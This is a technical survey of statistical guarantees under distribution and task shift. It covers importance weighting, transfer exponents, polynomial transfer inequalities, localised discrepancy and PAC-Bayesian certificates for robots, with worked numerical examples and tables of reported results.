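*Meta-Learning under Task Shift* (Sun, Tanaka and Iwata, 2024) applies importance weighting to whole tasks. In its experiments, each task is a small image-classification problem in which the model sees one to three labelled examples of each of 5 or 20 classes, then classifies new images from those classes. The method also uses 30 unlabelled tasks from the target distribution.

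To compute the weights, Sun and colleagues first train a network on the source tasks that turns each image into a list of features. They then measure the distance between two tasks by the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar images are across the two tasks with how similar they are within each. They use this distance to make a kernel density estimate of each population, with tasks as the points, and take the ratio of the two estimates as the weight. They acknowledge the usual problem with small denominators.

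For two of the data sets, miniImageNet (100 classes of photographs) and Omniglot (1,623 handwritten characters), they created a shift by dividing the classes into two clusters. The training and validation classes came from all of one cluster and a tenth of the other, and the test classes came from the rest of the second cluster. For tieredImageNet, they kept an existing split in which the training and test classes belong to different broad categories. The table compares a prototypical network trained with their method to one trained without weights.

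| Data set | Labelled examples per class | Accuracy without weights | Accuracy with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 5 classes | 1 | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| miniImageNet, 5 classes | 3 | 36.5% | 43.6% |
| Omniglot, 20 classes | 1 | 68.9% | 92.9% |
| Omniglot, 20 classes | 3 | 87.4% | 97.1% |
| tieredImageNet, 5 classes | 1 | 32.9% | 38.3% |
| tieredImageNet, 5 classes | 3 | 44.1% | 51.8% |

Weighting also beat four other methods on every data set. The smallest gain in the table, 3.4 points, is about the size of its standard error, and each figure is an average over about 30 test tasks. The gains on Omniglot are far larger than the noise. Computing the weights added little to training time, which rose from 0.2 to 0.3 hours on miniImageNet.

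The gains may not come from the unbiasedness identity. No test class appears in training, so strictly speaking the target tasks could never have been source tasks, and the weights compare smoothed densities instead. The weights also seem mild. The paper's examples of a favoured and a disfavoured training task have weights of 1.324 and 0.816. Weights in that range shift training towards tasks that resemble the target tasks, but they do not reproduce the target mix.

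In this experiment, Sun and colleagues trained on 250,000 tasks per data set, but built the miniImageNet tasks from at most about 60 classes. Tasks that share classes are not independent, so the task count, and formulas based on it such as n/(1 + χ²), overstate how much information the tasks contain. The weights are computed from images without labels, so they would not reflect a change in the labelling rule.

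### Where weights make little difference

Weights matter most when no single answer suits every task, as with the setting u above. If one function is right for both populations and the learner is flexible enough to find it, the source data may be enough without weights.

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, prove a version of this for covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule from input to output does not. They study kernel ridge regression, which fits a function by minimising the squared error plus a penalty λ on the function's roughness. If Q/P never exceeds B, the unweighted method is minimax-optimal up to a factor of log n for a broad family of kernels. In the simplest case, with D coefficients to estimate and noise variance σ², the target error is of order

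σ² · B · D · log n / n.

n source points are therefore worth about n/B target points, ignoring the logarithm. The developers need to know B, or an upper limit on it, but not the ratio at each input.

The result depends on how the learner controls roughness. For many kernels the best penalty falls as B rises, and in one standard case a tenfold rise in B cuts the penalty by slightly more than half. Ma and colleagues show that constraining roughness is not a safe substitute for penalising it. If the learner may consider only functions at most as rough as the true one, its worst-case target error never shrinks on some problems with B of order n^(2/3), while the error of the penalised method falls like n^(−2/9).

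When Q/P is unbounded but χ²(Q‖P) is finite, Ma and colleagues use weights capped at √(n(1 + χ²)). For kernels whose component functions are bounded, this method is again minimax-optimal up to logarithmic factors, with 1 + χ² in place of B. They do not prove that the unweighted method fails in this case, but they remark that a property used in their first proof does not appear to hold.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, raise a more practical objection. They found that weights influence a deep network early in training, but the influence fades once the network classifies all its training data correctly. Each loss is then near zero, so multiplying it by a weight such as 2.5 changes little. L2 regularisation and batch normalisation restored part of the effect, but dropout did not. Byrd and Lipton doubt that adding regularisation is a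 good solution, because nobody knows how much of it corresponds to the correct weighting.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains why the effect of the weights fades by how gradient descent selects among solutions that all fit the data. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the paper also finds that weights can still affect generalisation when training stops after finitely many steps, through the margin by which the network separates the classes. The survey also describes a response to the fading by Lu and colleagues, who build the correction into the network's output function as a temperature and report that this works in overparameterised networks. A small project, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), replicated the main finding on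 photographs and again found that weights had a clear effect with L2 regularisation but not with dropout.

Reweighting has also shown little benefit in transformers. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reweighted pretraining tasks to be nearly uniform over the observed range and measured the effect on in-context learning, in which a trained model solves a new task from examples in its input. Performance improved slightly under large shifts when the pretraining tasks had heavy tails, but the effect was negligible when the tails were lighter.

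The objection applies to training. A weighted average of losses on held-out data still estimates any network's target loss, so developers can use the weights for evaluation even when weighting had no effect on training.

### What a target task is worth

If the developers have labelled target tasks, they can minimise a weighted sum of training losses, with weight α on the source average and 1 − α on the target average. Jose and colleagues analyse this sum for tasks, and *Information-theoretic analysis for transfer learning* (2020) uses it for individual data points. The sum gives every source task the same weight, so the source average is a biased estimate of the loss on target tasks.

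To see how to choose α, consider the simpler problem of estimating the target loss of a fixed system. Let b be the difference between the source and target losses, and let v_P and v_Q be the variances of one task's measured loss in each population. The mean squared error of the weighted sum is

α²(b² + v_P/n_P) + (1 − α)² v_Q/n_Q.

In the two-task example, b is 0.06. With one scored prediction per user, 1,000 source users and 50 target users, the best α is 0.35. The source users then add as much precision as 27 more target users. Even a million source users would add no more, because the bias stays the same. Exact importance weights remove the bias, and the 1,000 source users then add as much precision as about 430 target users.

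Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, prove a similar limit for learning a classifier. In their model, the source's decision boundary is a rotated version of the target's. Let s measure how strongly the source labels support the target's boundary, and τ how far the source may point in another direction. Up to constants, the best achievable excess error is

1 / (n_Q + n_P s² / (1 + n_P τ²)).

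If τ is zero, each source sample is worth s² target samples. Otherwise the whole source is worth at most s²/τ² target samples, however large it is. With s = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, 100 source samples are worth 20 target samples, 10,000 are worth 96, and the limit is 100.

A single α can also suit some inputs and harm others. Chen and Feng describe an input at which the target data favour one label with strength 0.2 and the source data favour the other with strength 0.3. The combined data give the wrong label there once α exceeds 0.4. Where the source density is higher, a smaller α is enough to cause this error. If the source labels are systematically reversed, no non-negative weights can recover the information in them, although flipping the labels would.

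Since b, s and τ are unknown, the developers must choose α with target data. Chen and Feng's method fits a source-assisted classifier, checks it on separate target data, and uses a target-only classifier if the check fails. In their model, the method comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate without knowing s or τ. Even if the source is useless, the method is nearly as good as target-only learning.

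*On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020) established the first minimax rates in terms of both source and target sample sizes, using a measure of relatedness called the transfer exponent, which the next section explains. In *Help Me Help You*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2026) ask when using both data sets is better than using the better one alone. In what they call the weak transfer regime, combining the data sets helps by at most a constant factor. Linear regression with squared error belongs to this regime, as does any problem with a convex loss and a convex class of predictors.

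In the strong regime, target data are needed only to rule out predictors that do well on the source but badly on the target, and the abundant source data can refine the choice among the rest. Suppose two image classifiers are both perfect on the source, but one relies on the background colour and is wrong on a quarter of target images. No amount of source data can distinguish them, but 11 labelled target images have a 96% chance of including at least one that the worse classifier gets wrong.

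Hanneke and Kpotufe also show that two obvious methods can miss the best rate even in the weak regime. One trains on the combined data, and the other trains a source predictor and a target predictor and picks between them by cross-validation on target data. Fine-tuning, which trains on the source and then adjusts on the target, can reach the best rate in the weak regime if the same predictor is best for both populations. Otherwise the source data may do harm. Their procedure is nearly optimal in both regimes, but it is mostly theoretical so far.

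Any such check is imprecise when the target sample is small. With 50 target users, the estimated difference between two predictors' error rates, both near 10%, has a standard error of about 6 percentage points if the predictors' errors are independent.

### Choosing a remedy

The table gives a rule, based on these results, for developers with n_P source tasks and n_Q labelled target tasks. They should use the first row that applies.

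| What the developers find | What to do |
|---|---|
| n_Q is large enough to certify the target loss alone (about 600 for a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence) | Measure the loss on target tasks |
| A credible upper limit on the shift keeps the possible rise in loss within tolerance | Keep the source guarantee, without weights |
| The weighted source loss differs from the loss on target tasks by more than sampling error | Look for new tasks, changed labels or a bad ratio estimate, and collect more target tasks |
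| KL(Q‖P) is at least log n_P, or the ESS is no larger than n_Q | Rely mainly on target tasks with a small α, or find weights based on fewer features |
| The ESS is several times n_Q | Reweight the source tasks and add the target tasks |

In the last row, the ESS must exceed n_Q by a wide margin because the ESS formula can overstate the value of the source tasks, and because errors in the ratio cause a bias that adding source tasks does not remove. If the ESS exceeds n_Q by a smaller margin, the developers can try both remedies and compare them on held-out target tasks. A classifier gives only a lower bound on KL(Q‖P), so it can rule out reweighting but cannot show that reweighting is safe.

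With 1,000 source users and 50 target users, the last row applies to the two-task shift. The ESS is 640, and weighting the two averages in proportion to 640 and 50 gives α = 0.93. The third check is weak here because the standard error of the target loss is 4.4 points, so only a disagreement of about 9 points or more would be noticeable. For the shift in 400 features, the ESS is 18, so the 50 target users are more informative than the 1,000 source users unless the developers can identify the few features that matter.

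## Guarantees that survive a very large or infinite ratio

The density ratio depends on every difference between P and Q, including differences that have little effect on the loss. Suppose each user of the health application has a long-run average blood sugar τ. Across users, τ is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 3 units higher at deployment than in training. Then Q/P has no upper bound, 1 + χ²(Q‖P) is about 8,100, and KL(P‖Q) is 4.5, so Theorem 4.1 of Jose and colleagues is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1.

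Suppose the meta-learner forecasts the same number u for every new user, and the loss on a user is (τ − u)². The average loss is 1 + u² over source users and 1 + (3 − u)² over target users. For every u, the target average is at most 10.9 times the source average. If the mean shifts by m standard deviations, this factor is about m² + 2 for large m, while 1 + χ² is exp(m²).

The maximum-ratio inequality has to hold for every possible loss, including one that is zero except on the tasks whose probability rises most, but no choice of u produces such a loss. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the maximum of Q/P with the largest factor by which squared error can grow from training to deployment, over all the predictors the learner can choose. This factor never exceeds the maximum of Q/P. For linear predictors,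 it can be finite even when the training inputs are discrete and the deployment inputs are continuous, which makes Q/P infinite.

### Transfer exponents

The excess error of a classifier is the difference between its error rate and the lowest error rate in its class. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, say that a source has transfer exponent ρ if, for some constant C, every classifier in the class satisfies

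target excess error ≤ C · (source excess error)^(1/ρ).

If ρ is small, a classifier that does well on the source must also do well on the target. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, credits Kpotufe and Martinet with the original version of the idea, which compares the probabilities of small balls of inputs under the source and target.

A bounded density ratio gives ρ = 1. Suppose one classifier h* in the class is right on every input. The excess error of any other classifier h is then the probability that h and h* disagree on an input. If Q/P never exceeds B, that probability is at most B times as large under Q as under P, so the definition holds with ρ = 1 and C = B.

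The exponent can also be 1 when the ratio is infinite. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* gives the example of classifiers that split space with a flat boundary through the origin. The source and target inputs lie on spheres of different radii, both centred at the origin. No input occurs in both populations, but each classifier has the same error on both, so ρ = 1 and C = 1.

The same paper uses thresholds on a line to show how the exponent behaves. Here is a version with numbers. The application should warn a user exactly when a risk score x is above 0, and the learner chooses a cut-off t. Scores lie between −1 and 1. At deployment they are uniform, but in training their density at x is |x|, so few training users have scores near the correct cut-off. A learner that chooses t instead of 0 is wrong on the scores between 0 and t. These have probability |t|/2 at deployment and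 t²/2 in training, so

target error = √(source error / 2).

The exponent is 2, and a source error of 0.5% means a target error of 5%. Q/P grows without limit near the cut-off, and the chi-squared divergence is infinite. The total variation distance is 0.25, which guarantees only that the target error is at most 25.5%. As developers collect more source data, the true target error goes to zero, but this bound never falls below 25%.

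Swapping the two populations makes training scores uniform and deployment scores rare near the cut-off. The target error becomes 2 × (source error)², and the exponent is ½. A source error of 0.5% now gives a target error of 0.005%. Total variation distance is symmetric, so it is 0.25 in both directions and cannot show which transfer is easier.

With an exponent below 1, source data are more useful than target data, which *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* calls super-transfer. In the swapped example, this happens because more of the source users have scores near the cut-off, where the learner needs them. It can also happen when the source labels are less noisy, for example if they come from a controlled laboratory and the target labels from ordinary use.

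Hanneke and Kpotufe express the exponent ρ as a sample size. If the same classifier is best for both populations, n source observations are as useful as about n^(1/ρ) target observations, up to constants. For example, 10,000 source observations are as useful as about 100 target observations when ρ = 2, while 100 source observations are as useful as about 10,000 target observations when ρ = ½.

Requiring one predictor to be best for both populations is a serious restriction when the observations are whole tasks. The last section described a shift where the best setting u is 0 for users of kind A and 1 for users of kind B. Source loss is lowest at u = 0.2, which has a source excess of zero and a target excess of 0.09. No finite exponent can therefore satisfy the definition, even though Q/P never exceeds 2.5.

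With many source data sets, the learner may not know which ones are informative. Hanneke and Kpotufe study the case where one classifier is best for every data set but the exponents differ. If the learner has a ranking of the data sets by exponent, it can combine them almost optimally. Without the ranking, if the labels are noisy enough and each data set is small, no learner can guarantee that its error falls as the number of data sets grows, because uninformative data sets can look just like informative ones and outnumber them. When label noise is low, pooling all the data is nearly optimal.

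### The polynomial transfer inequality

A transfer exponent is an assumption about a particular class, source and target. Kalavasis and colleagues instead prove a transfer inequality for a whole family of predictors, the polynomials of low degree. Let f be the fitted polynomial and f* the true one, both of degree at most d. Suppose the target density is log-concave, which means that its logarithm is a concave function. Normal and exponential densities have this property, as do uniform densities on an interval. Then

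E_Q[(f − f*)²] ≤ C_d · max(P/Q)^(2d) · E_P[(f − f*)²],

where C_d depends only on the degree.

This inequality uses P/Q instead of Q/P, so it can still hold when deployment adds inputs that training never included. For example, suppose the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the deployment inputs are uniform between 0 and 2. Then Q/P is infinite, but P/Q is at most 2. The squared error can grow at most 7.5-fold if f and f* are straight lines, and at most 127-fold if they are quadratics. The limit rises steeply with the degree because a more flexible curve can bend further from f* outside the training range.

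The proof relies on anti-concentration, which here means that a polynomial cannot be close to zero over most of a distribution and large on the rest. The Carbery–Wright inequality makes this precise. For a polynomial g of degree k and a log-concave Q,

Pr_Q(|g| ≤ γ) ≤ C · k · (γ / E_Q|g|)^(1/k),

where C is a universal constant. Suppose P/Q never exceeds B. The event |g| ≤ γ is then at most B times as likely under P as under Q. Choose γ so that this limit equals ½, which gives γ = E_Q|g| / (2CkB)^k. At least half of the source probability now lies where |g| is γ or more, so E_P|g| is at least γ/2. Rearranging gives

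E_Q|g| ≤ 2 · (2CkB)^k · E_P|g|.

Setting g = (f − f*)², which has degree 2d, gives the transfer inequality.

If both ratios are infinite, Kalavasis and colleagues use a log-concave distribution μ that covers the source and the target. The factor max(P/Q)^(2d) becomes max(Q/μ) · max(P/μ)^(2d). For a source uniform between 0 and 1 and a target uniform between 2 and 3, μ can be uniform between 0 and 3. Then max(Q/μ) and max(P/μ) are both 3, and the full factor is 3^(2d+1) times C_d.

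For two normal distributions P and Q with standard deviation 1 and means m apart, μ can be built from the outer half of each bell curve, joined by a flat stretch. Neither P/μ nor Q/μ exceeds 1 + m/√(2π). The penalty in the guarantee therefore grows like a power of m, while 1 + χ² grows like exp(m²) and the maximum of Q/P is infinite.

The same method works when the shift affects outcomes instead of inputs. Suppose a glucose sensor records only readings within a certain range. Each reading is a true value plus standard normal noise, and for every input it has probability at least a of falling in that range. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a model's mean squared error over all readings is at most C/a² times its error over the recorded ones, where C is a universal constant. This holds for any model, including a neural network, because the squared error is quadratic in the reading, however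 complicated the model is as a function of the input.

### Binary features and ReLU networks

The inequality fails for binary features. Suppose each feature is −1 or 1, and x₁ = 1 means that the user takes a certain drug. No training user takes it, but half of the deployment users do. If the true outcome is x₁ + 1 and the fitted model always predicts 0, the model is right for every training user and off by 2 for every user who takes the drug. The mean squared error is 0 on the source and 2 on the target, so no finite multiple of the source error bounds the target error, even though x₁ + 1 has degree 1 and P/Q never exceeds 2. The proof fails because x₁ + 1 is zero on half of the target population, which the Carbery–Wright inequality rules out for log-concave distributions.

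Kalavasis and colleagues recover a transfer inequality for binary features by requiring that no feature has much influence on the error f − f*. A feature's influence is the share of the error's variance that comes from terms containing it. In the counterexample, x₁ has influence 1. If training covers half the population and the error is linear, the largest influence must be below a constant times (½)⁸ ≈ 0.004. The developers cannot test this on source data alone, because x₁ has the same value for every source user and they therefore cannot measure its effect.

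The paper also follows a simple linear network as it trains on data where one feature never changes. The condition holds early on and fails later. The training error then goes to zero, but the error over all possible inputs does not.

Kalavasis and colleagues trained a degree-20 polynomial and a six-layer neural network on the function sin(2πx) · sin(2πy). The network used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The training points filled a rectangle 1 unit wide and 2 units high, and they plotted both fitted functions over a surrounding square with sides of 10 units. Both models learned the function on the rectangle. The polynomial also matched it on a significant part of the area outside the rectangle, but the network failed there.

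The inequality does not explain the polynomial's success quantitatively, because P/Q is 50 inside the rectangle and, with d = 20, the factor 50⁴⁰ is about 10⁶⁸. The polynomial also cannot match the function over the whole square, because the function rises and falls 20 times along the diagonal and only a polynomial of degree 40 or more could follow that. The experiment covers one kind of function and one network design, and Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether ReLU networks fail in general or something in their set-up caused the failure.

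They also point out that no similar inequality can hold for classification in general. If every training input lies well to one side of the true threshold, all the training labels are the same, and no learner can tell where the threshold is.

### Shifts that affect some features more than others

A shift can be large in some features and small in others. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot that may meet new payloads, terrain or lighting, and ask which change will hurt its performance most. They study predictors of the form f(a) + g(b), where a is the simple features and b the complex ones, and assume that the true function has this form and does not change.

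Suppose Q/P is at most 50 for a and b together but at most 2 for b alone. The standard bound multiplies the whole squared error by 50. Simchowitz and colleagues instead show that

target error ≤ 2 · (50 · error in f + 2 · total error),

where both errors on the right are source errors. Here the error in f leaves out any part that g can correct for. The new bound is better if the learner estimates f much more accurately than g. They prove that ordinary least squares does this when the class for f is much simpler than the class for g. If f is linear in a few features and g is a smooth function of one variable, for example, the error in f is of order 1/n and the total error is of order n^(−2/3). For n = 1,000 these are 0.001 and 0.01, ignoring constants. The standard bound is then 0.5 and the new one is 0.14.

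The theorem also requires a condition on how a and b depend on each other in training. Independence is enough if adding a constant to any g gives another function in its class.

Simchowitz and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic data, image benchmarks and imitation learning, and found that deep networks consistently withstood shifts in simple features better than shifts in complex ones. They judged how simple a feature was by how well the model generalised without shift. These networks do not have the additive form that the theorem assumes, so the experiments support the general idea more than the theorem.

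### Comparing only plausible predictors

The distance d in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues is a maximum over all pairs of predictors in the class, including ones that fit the source badly and that no learner would choose. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, take the maximum only over predictors with source error at most r. Their localised discrepancy, d_r, also counts only disagreements that are more common on the target than on the source. For any predictor with source error p ≤ r and target error q,

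q ≤ p + d_r + λ.

Here λ is the joint error from the original bound, and r must be larger than λ.

In one of their examples, the correct label changes at ½, the source inputs are uniform on a narrow interval around ½, and the target inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. If the source interval runs from 0.45 to 0.55, 90% of target inputs lie outside it and the original distance d is 0.9. But d_r is 0 for every r below ¼, because two cut-offs that both do well on the source must be close together, and they disagree less often on the target than on the source. If the two populations are swapped, d_r is 0.18 at r = 0.01, so by this measure transfer is easier from the narrow population to the wide one than in the other direction.

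*On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* argues that localisation is not a complete fix because, even among predictors with low source error, the difference between source and target error treats the two errors alike and so does not capture super-transfer. Zhang and colleagues respond with another version of d_r that raises the source disagreement to a power, much as a transfer exponent does.

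Wang and Mao apply a similar restriction to KL divergence and other f-divergences, which average a convex function of the density ratio. Their bound contains √(2·KL), so this term is smaller than the one from Pinsker's inequality only when the restricted KL divergence is less than a quarter of the full one. They also define a localised version, which gives an error bound that shrinks faster as the sample size grows. A training method based on their measure beat an earlier f-divergence method on three standard benchmarks, which is evidence that the measure is useful for training but doesn't show that it can certify a trained model.

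### Transferability indices

Zamolodtchikov replaces the density ratio with a condition on how thinly the source data cover the target. If p is the source density, the transferability index γ* is the upper limit of the values γ for which p(X)^(−γ) has a finite average over target inputs. The index is low if target inputs are often very rare in the source.

The theory covers regression where the true function is smooth and the same in both populations. For one input variable and a function that changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of input, the best possible squared error without a shift shrinks like n^(−2/3). Using source data alone, Zamolodtchikov's estimator achieves n^(−min(γ*, 2/3)), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the shift slows learning only if γ* is below 2/3.

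Suppose the source density P falls off like exp(−x) and the target density Q like exp(−0.8x). Q/P grows without limit as x increases, but γ* is 0.8, so the error still shrinks like n^(−2/3). If the target density instead falls off like exp(−0.5x), γ* is 0.5 and the error shrinks like n^(−1/2). Halving the error then takes 4 times as much data, compared with 2.8 times in the first case. The constant in front of the rate also depends on the shift and can be large.

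In the second example, target data can help more than the rate for either sample alone suggests. With a million source observations and 10,000 target observations, the error is of order 0.0010 using only the source sample, 0.0021 using only the target sample, and 0.0005 using both, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

The estimator averages over nearby observations and adjusts how many it uses at each point. It requires the smoothness of the true function as an input, but not γ*. The theory assumes that the probability of a small ball of inputs is roughly proportional to the density at its centre. This assumption excludes normal distributions and the training scores in the threshold example, whose density falls to zero at the cut-off.

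### What developers can check

All these results replace a condition on P and Q with one on the predictors or the true function, and the new condition may be harder to check. Kalavasis and colleagues raise this objection to transfer exponents, which they say do not indicate when transfer is possible. Developers could confirm an exponent directly only if they knew the target error of every classifier in the class, in which case they would not need the exponent.

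In the narrow-source example, suppose the correct label changes at ½, as before, but changes back at 0.8. The source data stay the same, since no source input is above 0.55, and so do the unlabelled target inputs. The discrepancy d_r is therefore still 0, and only labelled target data could reveal the change. But the classifier that is perfect on the source is now wrong on 20% of target inputs, and λ has risen from 0 to 0.2.

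The problem is worse for neural networks. A large network can represent functions that agree on all the source inputs and differ by any amount elsewhere, so the largest growth factor over the class is infinite, as it was for x₁ + 1. Training may never produce such functions, but a guarantee that relied on this would have to describe the training algorithm as well as the class. Kalavasis and colleagues list this as an open problem. Localised discrepancies are also hard to calculate, because d_r is a maximum over all networks with low source error, and a search gives only a lower bound on it.

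The conditions are easier to check for simple models. If a predictor is linear in a fixed list of features, the growth factor depends only on the averages of the features and of their products, which developers can estimate from unlabelled data. In the earlier example with small shifts in 400 features, 1 + χ² is 55, but the squared error of a linear predictor can grow at most 5.8-fold. This calculation assumes that the true function is linear in the same features over the whole target population.

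| Result | What developers can check | What they must assume | Inputs or whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer exponent | With unlabelled data, how often candidate classifiers disagree in each population | One predictor is best for both populations | The definition fits both; the sample-size results cover inputs |
| Polynomial inequality | The degree of the fitted model; a rough estimate of P/Q | The true function is close to a low-degree polynomial; a log-concave distribution covers source and target | Inputs, and tasks if the loss is a polynomial in the task's parameters |
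| Truncated outcomes | The range that was recorded | The noise is normal; the range has probability at least a for every input | Outcomes |
| Uneven shift across features | Total error on held-back source data; which features shifted most | The true function is additive and does not change | Inputs |
| Localised discrepancy | An estimate of d_r for simple classes, from labelled source and unlabelled target data | λ is small | Inputs |
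| Transferability index | Roughly, how fast the tails of each sample thin out | The true function is smooth and does not change | Inputs |

Of these results, only the polynomial inequality has a proved application to shifts in whole tasks. Kalavasis and colleagues apply it to a simplified transformer layer that learns linear functions from examples in its input, where each task is a vector of weights. The layer's squared error is a polynomial in those weights, so the inequality covers a change in their distribution. The average blood sugar example at the start of this section works for the same reason, since (τ − u)² is a quadratic polynomial in τ. The loss in the earlier robot example jumps from 0 to 1 when the gap becomes too narrow, so no low-degree polynomial describes it.

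## Guarantees for robots and agents in new environments

Majumdar and colleagues give a guarantee for a simulated ground robot that must cross obstacle courses it has never seen. Each task is one obstacle course, and the loss is 1 if the robot collides and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is the collision rate. The robot's positions within a run depend on each other, but each run counts as one observation, and the courses are drawn independently from P.

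Each course contains 20 to 40 cylinders at random positions. The robot drives at 2.5 metres per second for five seconds and steers by weighting the distances that a depth sensor measures along 20 rays. It can use any of 50 steering rules. The prior π0 gives each rule the same probability, and training shifts probability towards the rules that work.

### A certificate for obstacle courses

Without a shift, the guarantee is a PAC-Bayesian bound in its KL form. With probability at least 1−δ, every posterior π satisfies

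kl(r(π)‖R_P(π)) ≤ [KL(π‖π0) + log(2√n/δ)] / n.

The certificate is the largest value of R_P(π) that satisfies this inequality. With 50 rules and a uniform prior, KL(π‖π0) is at most log 50, about 3.9. For 100 training courses and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is therefore between 0.076 and 0.115, and most of it comes from the confidence term.

With those 100 courses, Majumdar and colleagues guarantee a success rate of at least 82.2%. The true rate, which they estimated on 100,000 further courses, is about 91.3%. With 10,000 training courses, the guarantee rises to 90.4% and the true rate is 91.7%. A more flexible family of rules, with ten adjustable weights, had a true success rate of 92.5% after training on 100 courses, but a guarantee of only 77.6%.

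### Adding an allowance for shift

The robust version assumes that KL(Q‖P) ≤ B for some known number B. The certificate is then the largest q for which some p satisfies both

kl(r(π)‖p) ≤ [KL(π‖π0) + log(2√n/δ)] / n and kl(q‖p) ≤ B.

The first inequality bounds the source collision rate p, as before. The second, the KL inverse, bounds the target rate q given p. The certificate still holds with confidence 1−δ and covers every target distribution within the allowance. B must be infinite if deployment includes courses that could not occur in training.

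To test this, Majumdar and colleagues changed only the distribution of the obstacles' radius. All obstacles in a course share the same radius, which lies between 0.10 and 1.10 metres. Its position within that range follows a Beta(0.8, 1.25) distribution in training and a uniform Beta(1, 1) distribution at deployment. The average radius rises by 0.11 metres, or 41% of the robot's radius. KL(Q‖P) is 0.0819, and they set B to this value.

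| Training courses | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on source with allowance: bound on target collision rate | 0.276 | 0.238 | 0.197 | 0.185 |
| True target rate | 0.081 | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.080 |
| Trained on source without allowance: bound on source collision rate | 0.107 | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0.066 |
| True source rate | 0.057 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| Trained on target: bound on target collision rate | 0.170 | 0.138 | 0.110 | 0.096 |
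| True target rate | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The ordinary certificate would probably fail after this shift. With 10,000 courses it guarantees a collision rate of at most 6.6%, but even robots trained on the target courses collide about 8% of the time. The robust certificate holds but is loose. With 5,000 courses it guarantees a success rate of at least 80.3%, and the true rate is 91.8%.

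More source data would not tighten the bound much. Even if the developers knew that the source rate was 0.055, the second inequality would still allow a target rate of 0.168, about the same as the bound of 0.170 from only 500 target courses. Robots trained on source courses drive as well on target courses as robots trained on target courses, so in this experiment target courses improve only the certificate.

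Part of the looseness comes from the choice of divergence. Since both distributions are known, we can also calculate χ²(Q‖P), which is 0.185. Applying the chi-squared inequality to the ordinary certificate of 0.066 limits the target rate to 0.173 instead of 0.185. At 500 courses, the bound is 0.240 instead of 0.276.

### Who supplies the allowance

In the experiment, B is calculated from a formula for the divergence between two beta distributions. Someone deploying a real robot has no such formula and must choose B by judgement. If the true divergence is larger than B, the certificate does not apply. Estimating the divergence from data with a classifier gives only a lower limit, so the true value could still exceed B.

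Majumdar and colleagues also trained a drone's steering rules in simulation, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and then flew the drone around real obstacles. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. The guarantee does not account for differences between simulation and reality, and 20 trials are too few to confirm that it holds for real flights. From these trials, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the real success rate is at least about 72%.

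*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) gives a bound that covers every test distribution within a KL divergence of ρ from a learned distribution of training environments. The shift adds √(ρ/2) to the bound, and developers still choose ρ. This term comes from Pinsker's inequality, which is looser than the KL inverse. When the source bound is 0.066, a divergence of 0.0819 adds 0.20 with Pinsker's inequality and about 0.12 with the KL inverse.

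Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, object that the allowance in *PAC-Bayes Control* does not depend on the controller. This is true of the formula Majumdar and colleagues minimise in training, which adds B to a term for the source cost, but in their final certificate the allowance is smaller for a robot with a lower source collision rate. Two robots with the same source collision rate still get the same allowance, even if one copes much better with wide obstacles.

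Herceg and Antunes replace the KL divergence with Wasserstein distance, so a shift of size ρ adds at most Lρ to the expected loss, where L limits how fast a controller's loss changes with disturbances to the system. This holds even if the loss has no upper limit. L differs between controllers, so training can favour those less sensitive to disturbances. For a linear system with a loss proportional to the size of its response, L is the largest factor by which the controlled system amplifies a disturbance.

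The experiment simulated a moving mass over ten time steps. The disturbances were normally distributed with standard deviation 0.02 in each of 22 coordinates, and the radius ρ was 0.08. At deployment, the mean of the disturbances shifted by an amount within this radius. The bound without an allowance for shift failed at every sample size tested, while the robust bound held. The robust controller also had a lower loss on the shifted disturbances.

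A KL allowance would have been useless for a shift of this size. Moving the mean by 0.08 shifts it by four standard deviations, which gives a KL divergence of 8. For a loss between 0 and 1, the KL inverse then gives no useful bound unless the source loss is below about 0.0003. The Wasserstein bound avoids this problem by assuming that the loss changes gradually, but a collision loss does not. The developers must also choose ρ.

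### Testing the certificate in deployment

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, avoid choosing an allowance by comparing the source certificate with a few deployment trials. They draw one control policy from the posterior and keep it, because an average over π would require many policies to be run in each new environment. Let c be the certificate for this policy, with failure probability δ, and let r_k be its average loss in k deployment trials. With probability at least 1−δ−δ′, the rise in expected loss from source to target is at least

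r_k − √(log(1/δ′)/(2k)) − c.

If this number is positive, the robot reports a harmful shift. Changes that do not affect the robot's performance cannot systematically raise the number, however large the density ratio is. In simulated drone flights, two standard detectors reacted to such changes, but this method did not.

For a robot arm trained to grasp 500 mugs, c was 0.10 with δ = 0.01. When Farid and colleagues gave the arm bowls instead, their method detected the change after four trials in simulation and three on the real arm. With δ′ = 0.04, three failures in three trials would imply a rise in the failure rate of at least 1 − 0.73 − 0.10 = 0.17.

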